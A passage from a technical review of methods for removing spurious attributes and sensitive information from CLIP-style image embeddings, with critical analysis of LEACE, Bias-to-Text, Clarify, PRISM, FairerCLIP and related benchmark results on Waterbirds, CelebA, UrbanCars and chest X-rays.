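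After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theory requires. On new people, linear attackers scored only 0.538 to 0.554, but neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Attackers also given the class scored 0.860 to 0.900 within classes, keeping at least 91.5% of the advantage over guessing they had before LEACE.

Most of this leakage is nonlinear, so it does not follow from the theorem. For CLIP, a linear attacker who knew the class scored 0.579 on average, and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. The theorem predicts this increase with association. The CLIP embeddings came from just before the final projection into the joint embedding space, so the exact figures may not hold for the vectors that zero-shot classifiers use.

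The chest X-rays are a more realistic case. The class was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| Prediction | Unmodified | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
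| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for the task-conditional version. Leakage within a diagnosis was about the same for both. As in the bird example, LEACE mainly harmed performance on the common combinations, so a pneumothorax with a tube became harder to detect than one without. A neural network's score fell little in either case, because much of the information about the diagnosis remained in nonlinear form.

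The erased embeddings still reveal information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker using these embeddings predicted the presence of the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. A common privacy check would have missed this leakage because it compares predictions from the embeddings alone (0.804) with predictions from the diagnosis alone (0.886). The lower score for the embeddings wrongly suggests that they reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

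Some of this leakage could come from fitting the eraser on one set of patients and applying it to another, so He and colleagues also fitted both erasers on the embeddings they were going to release. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, which is the linear trace that the theorem predicts. After the task-conditional version, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483.

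The remedy helped most when class and attribute were closely associated. In the most strongly associated third of the CelebA pairs, it avoided about two thirds of the linear class loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between pictures with different attribute values. It made almost no difference in the middle third and did slightly worse than LEACE in the least associated third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The X-ray result is based on one pair of labels and only 170 pictures with a tube but no pneumothorax.

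### When reduced reliance is enough

A background that is still in the image embedding need not affect a classifier's predictions, as long as the class prompts do not differ along the background direction. Kumar and colleagues accept incomplete removal in practice if it does not destroy class features.

On Flickr30K, SFID reduced the gender skew of search results from 0.172 to 0.074, even though a linear probe could still predict gender with 94% accuracy afterwards. SPD removed far more of the linear signal but reduced the skew only slightly further, to 0.070, and this difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. CLIP-clip reduced the skew to 0.092. Recall in the top five results stayed between 81.8% and 83.5% for all three methods, compared with 83.1% for the unmodified model.

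Reduced reliance on the spurious attribute is enough for a zero-shot classifier with fixed classes, and worst-group accuracy tests for it directly. Reduced reliance is less reliable for a search engine, because each new query corresponds to a different direction in the embedding space. A correction that works for adjective queries may fail for activity queries, as the learned tokens of Berg and colleagues did.

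It is not enough if someone will train a new classifier on the embeddings, since the classifier can learn from whatever signal is left. Linear guardedness helps, but its protection depends on how many classes the classifier has. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class linear classifier trained on guarded embeddings cannot reveal the attribute, but with more classes they can reveal it completely. In the earlier example, where the remaining coordinate is 0 for women and 1 or −1 for men, a three-class linear classifier could assign one class to each value, and its predictions would identify every woman.

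Anyone who publishes embeddings or shares them with other organisations needs the strongest protection, because recipients can use neural networks and may already know the class. Neither version of LEACE provides this protection. He et al. recommend erasing nonlinearly within each class or, if that isn't possible, restricting who may use the data.

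## Testing whether the named feature is the one the model uses

A method can thoroughly erase the wrong attribute. The attribute's name usually comes from a person's guess or from a language model that has seen only the class names, and several kinds of evidence can seem to confirm that choice even when the classifier relies on something else.

### Four claims about an attribute

Take the suggestion that a bird classifier uses the background. It can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

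| Claim | Evidence needed | What else could produce that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding contains the background | A probe predicts it on new pictures | Nothing, but the classifier may ignore it |
| Errors are more common on some backgrounds | Error rates by background within one class | Another feature that tends to occur with that background |
| Changing the background changes the prediction | Predictions for pairs of pictures that differ only in the background | Side effects of the editing |
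| Removing the background's direction helps the worst group | Worst-group accuracy before and after, compared with removing unrelated directions | Removal of a related feature, or a shift in how often the classifier picks each class |

Only the third claim is about what the classifier uses. A probe cannot establish that claim, because it learns its own weights and can detect the background even when the background does not affect the class prompts' scores.

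Error rates can't establish that the model uses the named feature, such as the background, because pictures with different backgrounds usually differ in other ways too. They also may not reveal a shortcut when nearly all the test pictures fit the correlation.

An improvement in worst-group accuracy is also ambiguous evidence that the model uses the named feature. On Waterbirds, Dai and Joshi removed the direction of a random scene photograph and raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points. If removing a named direction doesn't improve accuracy, the model may still use the named feature, because the direction may have matched the attribute poorly. Supplying the true attributes, called oracle naming, helps distinguish a wrong name from a poorly matched direction.

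### An invented example with bamboo

Suppose a classifier sees 100 photographs of waterbirds.

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On water | 80 | 5 | 94% |
| On land, with bamboo | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| On land, without bamboo | 10 | 6 | 40% |

Accuracy is 40% on photographs with bamboo and 88% (79 of 90) on those without it. Bamboo appears in 35% of the errors but only 5% of the correctly classified photographs, so a search for features that distinguish errors would find it. But among photographs on land, accuracy is the same with or without bamboo. Bamboo is associated with errors only because every photograph containing it is on land.

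The same doubt applies to land, because the birds there may be smaller or partly hidden. Sorting the photographs by bird size would address the first possibility, but a feature that nobody recorded could still explain the errors. A more direct test is to paste the 20 land birds onto water. If only the background matters, the errors should fall from 12 to about 1. If they stay near 12, the birds themselves are harder to recognise.

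Removing the direction for a wrongly named feature could still help. The embedding of "bamboo" probably shares a component with those of "forest" and "land", so removing the bamboo direction might improve worst-group accuracy and seem to confirm that the model was relying on bamboo.

### Keywords from captions of the errors

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take names from a model's own errors. Their method, Bias-to-Text, usually handles one class at a time. A captioning model describes the misclassified validation pictures, and a keyword extractor picks up to 20 words or short phrases from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword a:

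s(a) = mean cos(a, wrong pictures) − mean cos(a, correct pictures)

A high score means that the misclassified pictures resemble the keyword more than the correctly classified ones do. Some published scores exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, so they are probably multiplied by 100. The last step is to check the classifier's accuracy on the pictures that match the keyword.

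The table gives examples, with accuracy in per cent. The classifier for the ImageNet classes was CLIP itself.

| Class | Accuracy on the class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy with keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond (CelebA) | 86.0 | man | 1.22 | 38.2 |
| Blond (CelebA) | 86.0 | player | 0.42 | 27.8 |
| Waterbird | 75.6 | forest | 2.12 | 61.5 |
| Waterbird | 75.6 | branch | 1.20 | 35.7 |
| Landbird | 89.9 | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4 |
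| Ant (ImageNet) | 30.0 | flower | 1.03 | 20.9 |
| Horizontal bar (ImageNet) | 70.8 | playground | 5.09 | 9.5 |

Bias-to-Text recovered the known shortcuts, gender on CelebA and background on Waterbirds, without a list of candidates. It also found suspected shortcuts that nobody had deliberately put in the data, such as flowers behind ants that CLIP mistook for bees. But "player" may be a real example of the bamboo problem. Accuracy is even lower for "player" than for "man", perhaps only because most of the players in these pictures are men.

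Some keywords come from wrong labels rather than a shortcut. For example, the keyword "bee" for ImageNet pictures labelled "fly" came from pictures that show bees, so the classifier was right.

To validate the score, Kim and colleagues compared it with a second measure on the waterbird class. They ranked the pictures by their similarity to a keyword and calculated how often a correctly classified picture ranked above a misclassified one. For "bamboo", which had a score of 2.85, the result was 0.29; a result of 0.5 would mean no relation. Across keywords, the correlation between the two measures was −0.95.

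This is weak support, because both measures compare the same CLIP similarities for the same two sets of pictures. If the misclassified pictures are more similar to "bamboo" on average, they will usually also rank higher, whether or not CLIP recognises bamboo. The accuracy figures in the table are a more independent check. Their correlation with the score is only about −0.06 across the 20 waterbird keywords in the paper's full list. Two keywords, "area" and "great bird", have an accuracy of zero, probably because each matches very few pictures. Without them, the correlation is about −0.4.

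The score also reflects which pictures the classifier gets wrong rather than how many. Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to minimise its loss on the worst group. This training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.6% to 89.9%, but lowered the score for "forest" only from 2.27 to 1.97. The score stays high if most of the few remaining errors are still on pictures of forests.

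Using CLIP to score the keywords adds another circularity, because the default captioning model, ClipCap, also works from CLIP's image embeddings. In the ImageNet tests, all three components depended on CLIP. If CLIP's embeddings don't separate bees from flowers well, an ant image that CLIP embeds close to bees may also get a high similarity to "flower", even with no flower in the picture. Kim and colleagues warn that the captioning and scoring models may both be biased and that people should make the final judgement.

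Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach", and three other scoring models ranked the main keywords similarly. This agreement makes it less likely that the keywords come from a quirk of one model, but models that learned from similar web data may share mistakes. The method is less reliable outside everyday photographs, where ClipCap, for example, described chest X-rays with phrases such as "broken nose".

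The keywords can still be useful for training. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to assign pictures to groups named by the keywords, then trained a classifier to do well on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on CelebA and 90.7% on Waterbirds, slightly higher than with the true group labels (90.0% and 89.9%). When they added the meaningless keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was still 90.0%. A classifier can therefore be robust even when one of the keywords is meaningless, so good results do not confirm every keyword in the list.

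### Failures described by people

In Clarify, a system by Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, a person looks at the errors and supplies the name. The screen shows correctly classified pictures of one class on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". CLIP then splits the pictures by their similarity to the phrase, and the user sees an error score:

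error score = 2 × (A − 0.5)

A is the accuracy with which the best similarity threshold separates errors from correct predictions, giving both sets equal weight. A useless phrase scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If CLIP detected every feature perfectly in the invented example, "bamboo" would score 0.30 and "land", the broader and better explanation, would score 0.61. A user who thought only of bamboo would still see a respectable score.

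After the user settles on a phrase for a class, Clarify retrains the classifier's last layer. It splits that class's training images by whether they match the phrase and minimises the larger of the two groups' average losses, so the classifier has to work on both groups.

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people who had some programming experience but were not machine-learning experts. The participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50 CLIP encoder.

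| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 63.4 | 31.1 |
| Class labels, classes weighted equally | 48.6 | 65.8 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 83.7 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 88.8 |
| True group labels | 81.3 | 89.2 |

The best participants did as well as training with true group labels. These results are somewhat optimistic because each participant was scored on their phrase with the highest worst-group accuracy, and finding that phrase requires the group labels that Clarify is meant to replace.

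For CelebA, each participant's phrase with the highest error score was almost always about gender or hair shade. The phrases that gave the best classifiers were much more varied, and included "glasses", "smiles", "pink" and "white backgrounds". Only seven of the 26 mentioned men or women. A phrase that predicts the errors well is therefore often not the one that helps most in training, and phrases can help without naming the shortcut.

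One possible reason is that splitting the blond pictures by almost any phrase gives this rare class more weight. Weighting the classes equally, without using any phrases, raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8%. Retraining with random phrases would show how much of the remaining improvement depends on the content of the phrases people wrote.

Lee and colleagues also ran Clarify on ImageNet themselves, with automatically extracted keywords as suggestions, and described 31 difficult subsets. For example, a standard model recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed all those on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 subsets from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The standard model also did worse on these subsets in a separately collected version of ImageNet, so they were not just accidents of the pictures used to find them. But several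 phrases, such as "tea cup" for the class "cup", name a variety of the object instead of a spurious attribute. Low accuracy on those subsets shows that the model often fails to recognise that variety, but not necessarily that it relies on a shortcut.

### Where automatic keywords go wrong

The appendix to *Clarify* compares these descriptions with Bias-to-Text on the same ImageNet classes. The description chosen by Lee and colleagues was never the top automatic keyword and was among the top ten for only 5 of the 31 classes.

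Many of the keywords described the class or something very close to it, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. Others applied to very few pictures. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, and the top keyword for "spotlight" was "street lamp", which matched a single misclassified picture. With so few pictures, a keyword can have low accuracy by chance. If a classifier gets half of a class wrong, three randomly chosen pictures from it will all be errors about one time in eight, so a long list of rare keywords will include several with an accuracy of zero.

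Accuracy averaged 45.2% on the subsets that the top automatic keywords picked out and 21.1% on those that Lee and colleagues described. Retraining with the automatic keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the subsets those keywords picked out, to 44.3%. The comparison is biased towards Clarify, because Lee and colleagues had already found a problem by hand in each of the 31 classes.

People also miss failures. Some participants wrote phrases that were too general or only described the class, and some noticed only large, obvious objects. Both methods can find only failures that can be described in a short phrase that CLIP can match to images.

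### Gradient probes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classifier's internal activations instead of from words. Its method needs pictures with class labels but no attribute labels. It takes the pictures that the classifier assigns to one class, cuts them into patches and breaks the patches' activations into a small number of concepts, ten in the tests on photographs. Each concept is a direction that can be added but not subtracted, and a person can inspect the patches that activate it most.

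To find the suspicious concepts, the method takes a misclassified picture with activations a and moves them one step in the direction that most reduces the loss L for the correct class:

a′ = a − η∇L

where η is the step size. For waterbirds that the classifier missed, it measures how much more often each concept is active after the step. For landbirds that the classifier called waterbirds, it measures how much less often. The bias score is the average of the two. Suppose a "waves" concept is active in 20% of the missed waterbirds before the step and 90% after it, and in 90% of the mistaken landbirds before and 30% after. Its score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues use.

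The reasoning is that a missed waterbird still has a beak and feathers, so the missing cue is probably the water. This can fail if the bird is small or hidden, because the step may then activate a genuine bird concept too. With two classes and a linear last layer, the gradient also points the same way for every missed waterbird. The step therefore mostly shows which concepts the last layer counts toward "waterbird", and the pictures differ only in which of those concepts were already active.

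This is still closer to the classifier's decision than a keyword is. Vitry and colleagues tested it by deleting the high-scoring concepts from the activations and comparing the results with those from deleting the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Test set | Unmodified | High-scoring concepts deleted | Random concepts deleted |
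|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |

On Waterbirds, the random control makes it unlikely that deleting arbitrary concepts would have helped. On CelebA, the control's results varied too much between runs (a standard error of 17.9 points) to be convincing. The method gave mixed results on coloured digits. Vitry and colleagues checked their threshold of 0.55 against the known backgrounds in Waterbirds, which a user who does not know the shortcut could not do.

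On CelebA, the high-scoring concepts matched the gender labels only weakly. The average correlation was 0.16 where the match was statistically significant, compared with 0.39 for the background on Waterbirds. The patches for the CelebA concepts mostly showed the length and shape of the hair. The classifier may use hair length, which is related to gender, or it may use cues spread over the whole face that small patches cannot capture. If it uses hair length, then "hair length" is a more accurate name for the shortcut than the conventional "gender".

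### Blocking regions and changing pictures

Agarwal and colleagues attributed CLIP's errors to backgrounds using region importance, a method that blocks part of a picture to test whether it matters. Their examples show why accuracy is a poor guide to whether CLIP relies on the background. CLIP correctly labelled a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, by relying on the water around it, so a list of errors would omit that picture. It also mistook a jaguar for a cheetah while relying on the animal itself, so the list would include an error unrelated to the background.

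To check that the regions matter, Agarwal and colleagues gradually replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, up to about half the picture. Accuracy fell faster than with any other explanation method they tried, with an area under the accuracy curve of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the next best method.

A region map shows a location but can't identify the attribute involved, because attributes such as gender, age and hair length occupy much the same pixels on a face. The method also measures the drop in similarity to one label, while the prediction depends on how the similarities to different labels compare, so a region can look important without affecting the prediction.

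Editing the named feature in an image is a direct test of whether the model uses it. When Agarwal and colleagues placed objects in new settings, performance fell by 24 points on average, but some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. A name such as "background" can therefore be right for one class and wrong for another in the same model.

An image edit can change more than intended, such as by slightly redrawing the bird or leaving artefacts around its outline. A useful control is to replace one water scene with another. If moving birds from water to land changes 30% of the predictions and moving them to a different lake changes 10%, only about 20 of the 30 percentage points are due to the type of background. These swaps are easy in composite datasets such as Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Gender is much harder to isolate, because changing the apparent gender of a face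 also changes features such as the hair, jaw or make-up.

Image generators can also suggest which features to test. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam et al., 2026) keeps the image encoder frozen and adjusts the embeddings of some training pictures until a classifier trained on them does better on the hardest validation pictures. The adjusted embeddings then go to unCLIP, which generates pictures from CLIP image embeddings. If the pictures generated from adjusted landbird embeddings show more water around the birds, the classifier may have been relying on the background. But the adjustment is meant to produce useful training examples, so it may change several features at once, and a person still has to name the difference. That name needs the same before-and-after test as any other.

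### When random words work as well as descriptions

Research on ordinary classification gives reason for caution about inferring what a phrase means from how well it works. In an earlier method, GPT-3 wrote visual descriptions for each class, such as "a waffle, which has a round shape", and the class's score was the picture's average similarity to them. This improved CLIP's accuracy, apparently because the descriptions identified relevant visual features.

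In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over eight datasets with ViT-B/32.

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| Descriptions from GPT-3 | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| One random set of GPT-3 descriptions for all classes | 58.16 |
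| GPT-3 descriptions with the words scrambled | 57.55 |
| Another class's GPT-3 descriptions | 55.03 |

Random text did exactly as well as the descriptions with this encoder, and slightly worse with two others. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over many prompts, which makes the class embedding less dependent on any one wording. When Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching description instead of averaging, the gain disappeared.

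However, CLIP does respond to the content of the descriptions, because descriptions that belonged to another class lowered accuracy below that of the plain class name. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more individual predictions than random text did, even where the random text was more accurate. With a general category such as "food" in the prompt, adding GPT-3's descriptions to the random text raised accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

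*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects by removing the class name from the descriptions, so that averaging could no longer improve its embedding. With no class name in the final score, randomly assigned descriptions classified 0.08% of ImageNet images correctly, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A language model's descriptions reached 11.65%, so they contain some usable meaning. Descriptions that Ma and colleagues selected using labelled images reached 50.10%, but that figure is not comparable because they were used only to choose among three classes that CLIP had already shortlisted from the class names.

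The same caution applies to correcting a shortcut with words. Kim and colleagues added their keywords to CLIP's class prompts, as in "a photo of a landbird in the forest", and averaged over the resulting prompts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 50.3% to 61.7% with high-scoring keywords, but only to 53.7% with the plain group names. Low-scoring keywords such as "bird" reduced it to 45.4%, so averaging over extra words does not always help. But there were also many more high-scoring keywords than group names, so part of their advantage could come from averaging over more prompts. Averaging over an equal number of unrelated scene phrases, such as "in the kitchen", would test whether forests and oceans matter in particular.

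## Separating errors of naming from errors of removal

A correction specified in words can fail because the words name the wrong feature or because removing the right feature damages something else. In October 2026, Mertia and colleagues tried to separate these failures on UrbanCars. They ran the same methods first with attributes proposed by a language model and then with oracle naming, in which an expert supplied the true attributes. Using the correct names recovered some of the lost accuracy, but a linear classifier trained on untreated embeddings still did better.

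### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars because most earlier test sets had only one shortcut. Its two classes are urban cars (sedans and hatchbacks) and country cars (trucks and vans). The background and the added object each match the class in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 pictures.

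An ordinary classifier was 97.6% accurate on the training mix of groups. Its accuracy was 15 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were. Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to do well on their worst group, but labelled only one of the shortcuts. With background labels, the background gap shrank to 4 points and the object gap grew to 27. With object labels, the object gap almost vanished and the background gap grew to 31. They named this pattern after the fairground game Whac-A-Mole.

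*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the pattern with a simple linear model. A picture's score is the strength of the evidence for the real class, plus the strength of each shortcut that agrees with the class, minus the strength of each that disagrees. The classifier is right when the score is positive. For example, the car might contribute 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5.

| Picture | Both shortcuts in use | Background no longer in use |
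|---|---|---|
| Unusual object only | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both unusual | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The classifier got pictures with an unusual object right only because the background outweighed the object, so it gets them wrong once the background is neutralised. The lowest score still rises, from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, neutralising a shortcut can lower accuracy for some groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. Tests on bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark, were consistent with this. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

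UrbanCars suits a test of naming because a language model can infer the usual backgrounds from the class names but supposedly can't infer the pasted objects. This contrast is weaker than Mertia and colleagues suggest, because a language model could also guess some of the objects, such as fire hydrants among the urban objects and cows among the country ones.

Li and colleagues found a purer case in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. When the researchers added a similar watermark to test pictures, zero-shot CLIP became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons and 4 to 5 points less accurate overall. Someone who knew only the word "carton" would be unlikely to name the watermark as a shortcut.

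### What the correct names recover

Mertia and colleagues classified the pictures with the prompt-similarity rule, which is the usual zero-shot method. They also used a linear head, a classifier trained on the corrected embeddings of the labelled training pictures. The table gives the lower of the two class accuracies, in per cent, on pictures where both shortcuts mislead.

| Method | Source of the names | Prompt similarity | Linear head |
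|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | 0.00 | 38.71 |
| PRISM | Language model | 1.61 | 3.23 |
| PRISM | Oracle | 30.65 | 17.74 |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 6.45 | 11.29 |
| PRISM-mini | Oracle | 9.68 | 20.97 |
| RoboShot | Language model | 0.00 | 8.06 |
| FairerCLIP | User | 58.06 | 8.06 |

The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 500 test pictures, about 62 in each of the eight groups. *Inference Dynamics* gives 1,000, but the percentages in the table fit groups of 62, so a difference of 1.61 points is one picture. Under the prompt-similarity rule, correct names raised PRISM's score from one picture to 19. With a linear head, they raised its score from two to 11, compared with 24 for the untreated embeddings.

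Each column needs its own baseline. The untreated 38.71% comes from a classifier trained on 8,000 labelled cars, so it is not a fair baseline for PRISM under prompt similarity. PRISM with correct names clearly improves on the proper baseline of 0%, although random guessing would get 50%. That 0% is uninformative, because the untreated prompt classifier was right on exactly half of all the pictures, as it would be if it always gave the same answer. Some of PRISM's gain could come from answering "urban" and "country" more evenly.

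The linear head provides the stronger evidence against the removal step. PRISM with the language model's names cost 35.5 points, and correct names recovered 14.5 of them, or about two fifths. For PRISM-mini, they recovered about a third. Overall accuracy with PRISM also fell, from 83.9% to 61.5% with the language model's names and 67.9% with the correct ones, so the methods did not trade average accuracy for robustness. (The main results list 81.18% as the untreated overall accuracy, but the supplement gives 83.87%, and the gap that Mertia and colleagues calculate also requires the higher figure.)

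The remaining loss need not come entirely from the removal step, because the oracle named the shortcuts correctly but not the classes. Body type defines the classes, but the expert descriptions call them "urban car" and "country car" and let the vehicle type vary freely. One of the urban cars, for example, is a black SUV. PRISM's loss function keeps sentences about different classes apart, but the only consistent difference between these sentences is the words "urban" and "country," which also describe the backgrounds. Nothing in that function rewards preserving the difference between a sedan and a truck. Repeating the test with body types as class names would show how much of the remaining loss this explains.

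### Does overlap between the shortcuts explain the rest?

Mertia and colleagues suggest another cause. They computed text-defined directions for the background and the object, left out the class component that the two share, and found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between them. They argue that when directions overlap this much, removing one leaves part of the other, and the classifier shifts to relying on what is left.

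The explanation based on the measured cosine remains a hypothesis. For PRISM-mini, overlap alone cannot explain the failure. Orthogonal projection removes the whole span of the attribute prompts, so if the prompts cover both shortcuts, it removes both text directions completely, whatever the angle between them. Whatever remains must lie outside that span, for instance because the shortcuts have different directions in images than in text, a difference that the cosine cannot show because it is computed only from text.

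The results by shortcut don't suggest a shift in reliance from one shortcut to the other either. With a linear head, accuracy fell for both kinds of unusual picture, whereas such a shift should have raised it for one kind and lowered it for the other.

| Embeddings | Unusual background | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| PRISM, language model's names | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| PRISM, oracle | 49.2 | 45.2 |
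| PRISM-mini, language model's names | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| PRISM-mini, oracle | 56.5 | 57.3 |

These figures also don't support the claim that the language model found the background and missed the object, since its names did about equally badly on both. In Alavi's model, weakening a shortcut cannot lower worst-group accuracy, but weakening the class evidence can. The fall in every column therefore looks more like damage to the class evidence than a Whac-A-Mole effect. Running the oracle test with only one shortcut named at a time would help settle this.

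Projection can still strengthen other associations. Gerych and colleagues, in *Wring Out the Bias*, derive by how much. Let v be a prompt embedding and Pv the part that projection removes. For an attribute perpendicular to the deleted subspace, the difference between the prompt's similarities to two attribute values grows by the factor

‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖

If projection halves the prompt embedding's length, the difference doubles. For a single search query, this factor multiplies the similarity to every picture equally, so it cannot change the ranking by itself. It can matter in classification if projection shrinks the class prompts by different amounts.

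Their test on CelebA measured the side effects of correcting for gender on worst-group accuracy for hair colour. They grouped the corrected pictures by gender and then by attributes that the correction had ignored. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
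| Rotation | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| *FairerCLIP* | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

*FairerCLIP* improved results most on the named attribute and worsened them most on the others. The losses were small for all three methods, at most 5 points. Gerych and colleagues propose rotation to avoid the amplification, but it was not consistently better than projection on the other attributes.

### When named attributes help

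A phrase can be enough on datasets with a single shortcut. The next table gives worst-group accuracy (%) from Mertia and colleagues, first for prompt similarity and then for a linear head. The correlation is broken in 1% of the training pictures in BAR, 0.5% in BFFHQ and 5% in Waterbirds.

| Method | BAR | BFFHQ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 74.7 / 70.4 | 37.6 / 78.0 | 39.6 / 73.7 |
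| RoboShot | 0.0 / 54.9 | 2.8 / 56.0 | 41.9 / 63.6 |
| PRISM-mini | 74.7 / 57.8 | 39.2 / 57.2 | 53.4 / 70.6 |
| PRISM | 76.1 / 81.7 | 87.6 / 83.2 | 67.9 / 64.8 |
| FairerCLIP | 59.2 / 16.8 | 38.0 / 42.4 | 77.4 / 60.9 |

On BFFHQ, PRISM raised worst-group accuracy by 50 points, to 87.6%, when images were classified by prompt similarity. It used no training images, yet outperformed a linear head trained on the untreated embeddings, which reached 78.0%. PRISM-mini gained less than 2 points. Both variants get their attributes from a language model, so unless the lists differed greatly, the gap between them comes from how they remove the attribute.

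On BAR, removing directions with RoboShot reduced worst-group accuracy from 74.7% to zero and overall accuracy from 96.5% to 24.1%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six actions. A linear head trained on the same edited embeddings was still 92.1% accurate overall. The edited embeddings therefore kept most of the information about the actions, but the images were no longer aligned with the class prompts.

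The Waterbirds results complicate the explanation that two overlapping shortcuts cause the trouble. Waterbirds has only one shortcut, which is very well known, but with a linear head all four methods did 3 to 13 points worse than no correction. None of these methods guarantees linear guardedness, so a new head can still use any trace of the background that the correction missed.

*FairerCLIP* is the main counterexample on UrbanCars. Its user names the attribute in words, and under prompt similarity it reached 58.06% accuracy where both shortcuts mislead, almost twice PRISM's accuracy with oracle names. It also learns from the task's own pictures, so it doesn't have to assume that a shortcut has the same direction in text and images. Its 8.06% accuracy with a linear head is harder to interpret. For two classes, the prompt-similarity rule is itself a linear classifier, so a linear head could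 have matched it on the same embeddings. The head's overall accuracy was only 50.8%, compared with 81.3% for the prompts, which suggests a problem with how it learned from the skewed training set.

Alavi separated naming from removal by editing pictures instead of embeddings. The method captions pictures that a classifier gets wrong and pictures it classifies confidently, and a language model uses the differences to suggest possible shortcuts. The method then edits each suspected feature and checks whether the classifier's output changes. On UrbanCars, it named both shortcuts, the background and the object. Retraining on edited pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% when the edits came from the benchmark's own tools for swapping backgrounds and objects, but only to 72.0% when an image generator made them. Across the tests with a known background, only 14% to 43% of the generated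 edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. Correct names were again not enough to ensure removal, though these results come from a fully trained network rather than frozen CLIP embeddings.

### Correcting a shortcut without naming it

A method that names no attribute must still distinguish shortcuts from class features. Alavi points out that no method can do this from the training data alone, because two causal explanations can produce exactly the same data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. Each of the following methods therefore assumes something about what shortcuts look like.

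Guimard and colleagues assume that features not specific to the class prompt are likely to be spurious. The version of SEM that names no attribute uses only text and a sparse autoencoder that they trained on 8.5 million captions, so it needs no labels or images. Comparing it with the versions that accept attribute prompts is another test of what naming the attribute contributes. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the version that uses both paraphrases and attribute prompts in the last column.

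| Encoder and test set | Unmodified | No attribute named | Attribute named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 25.0 | 49.6 | 54.5 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 39.6 | 52.3 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B/16, CelebA | 61.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 78.0 | 74.4 | 82.0 |

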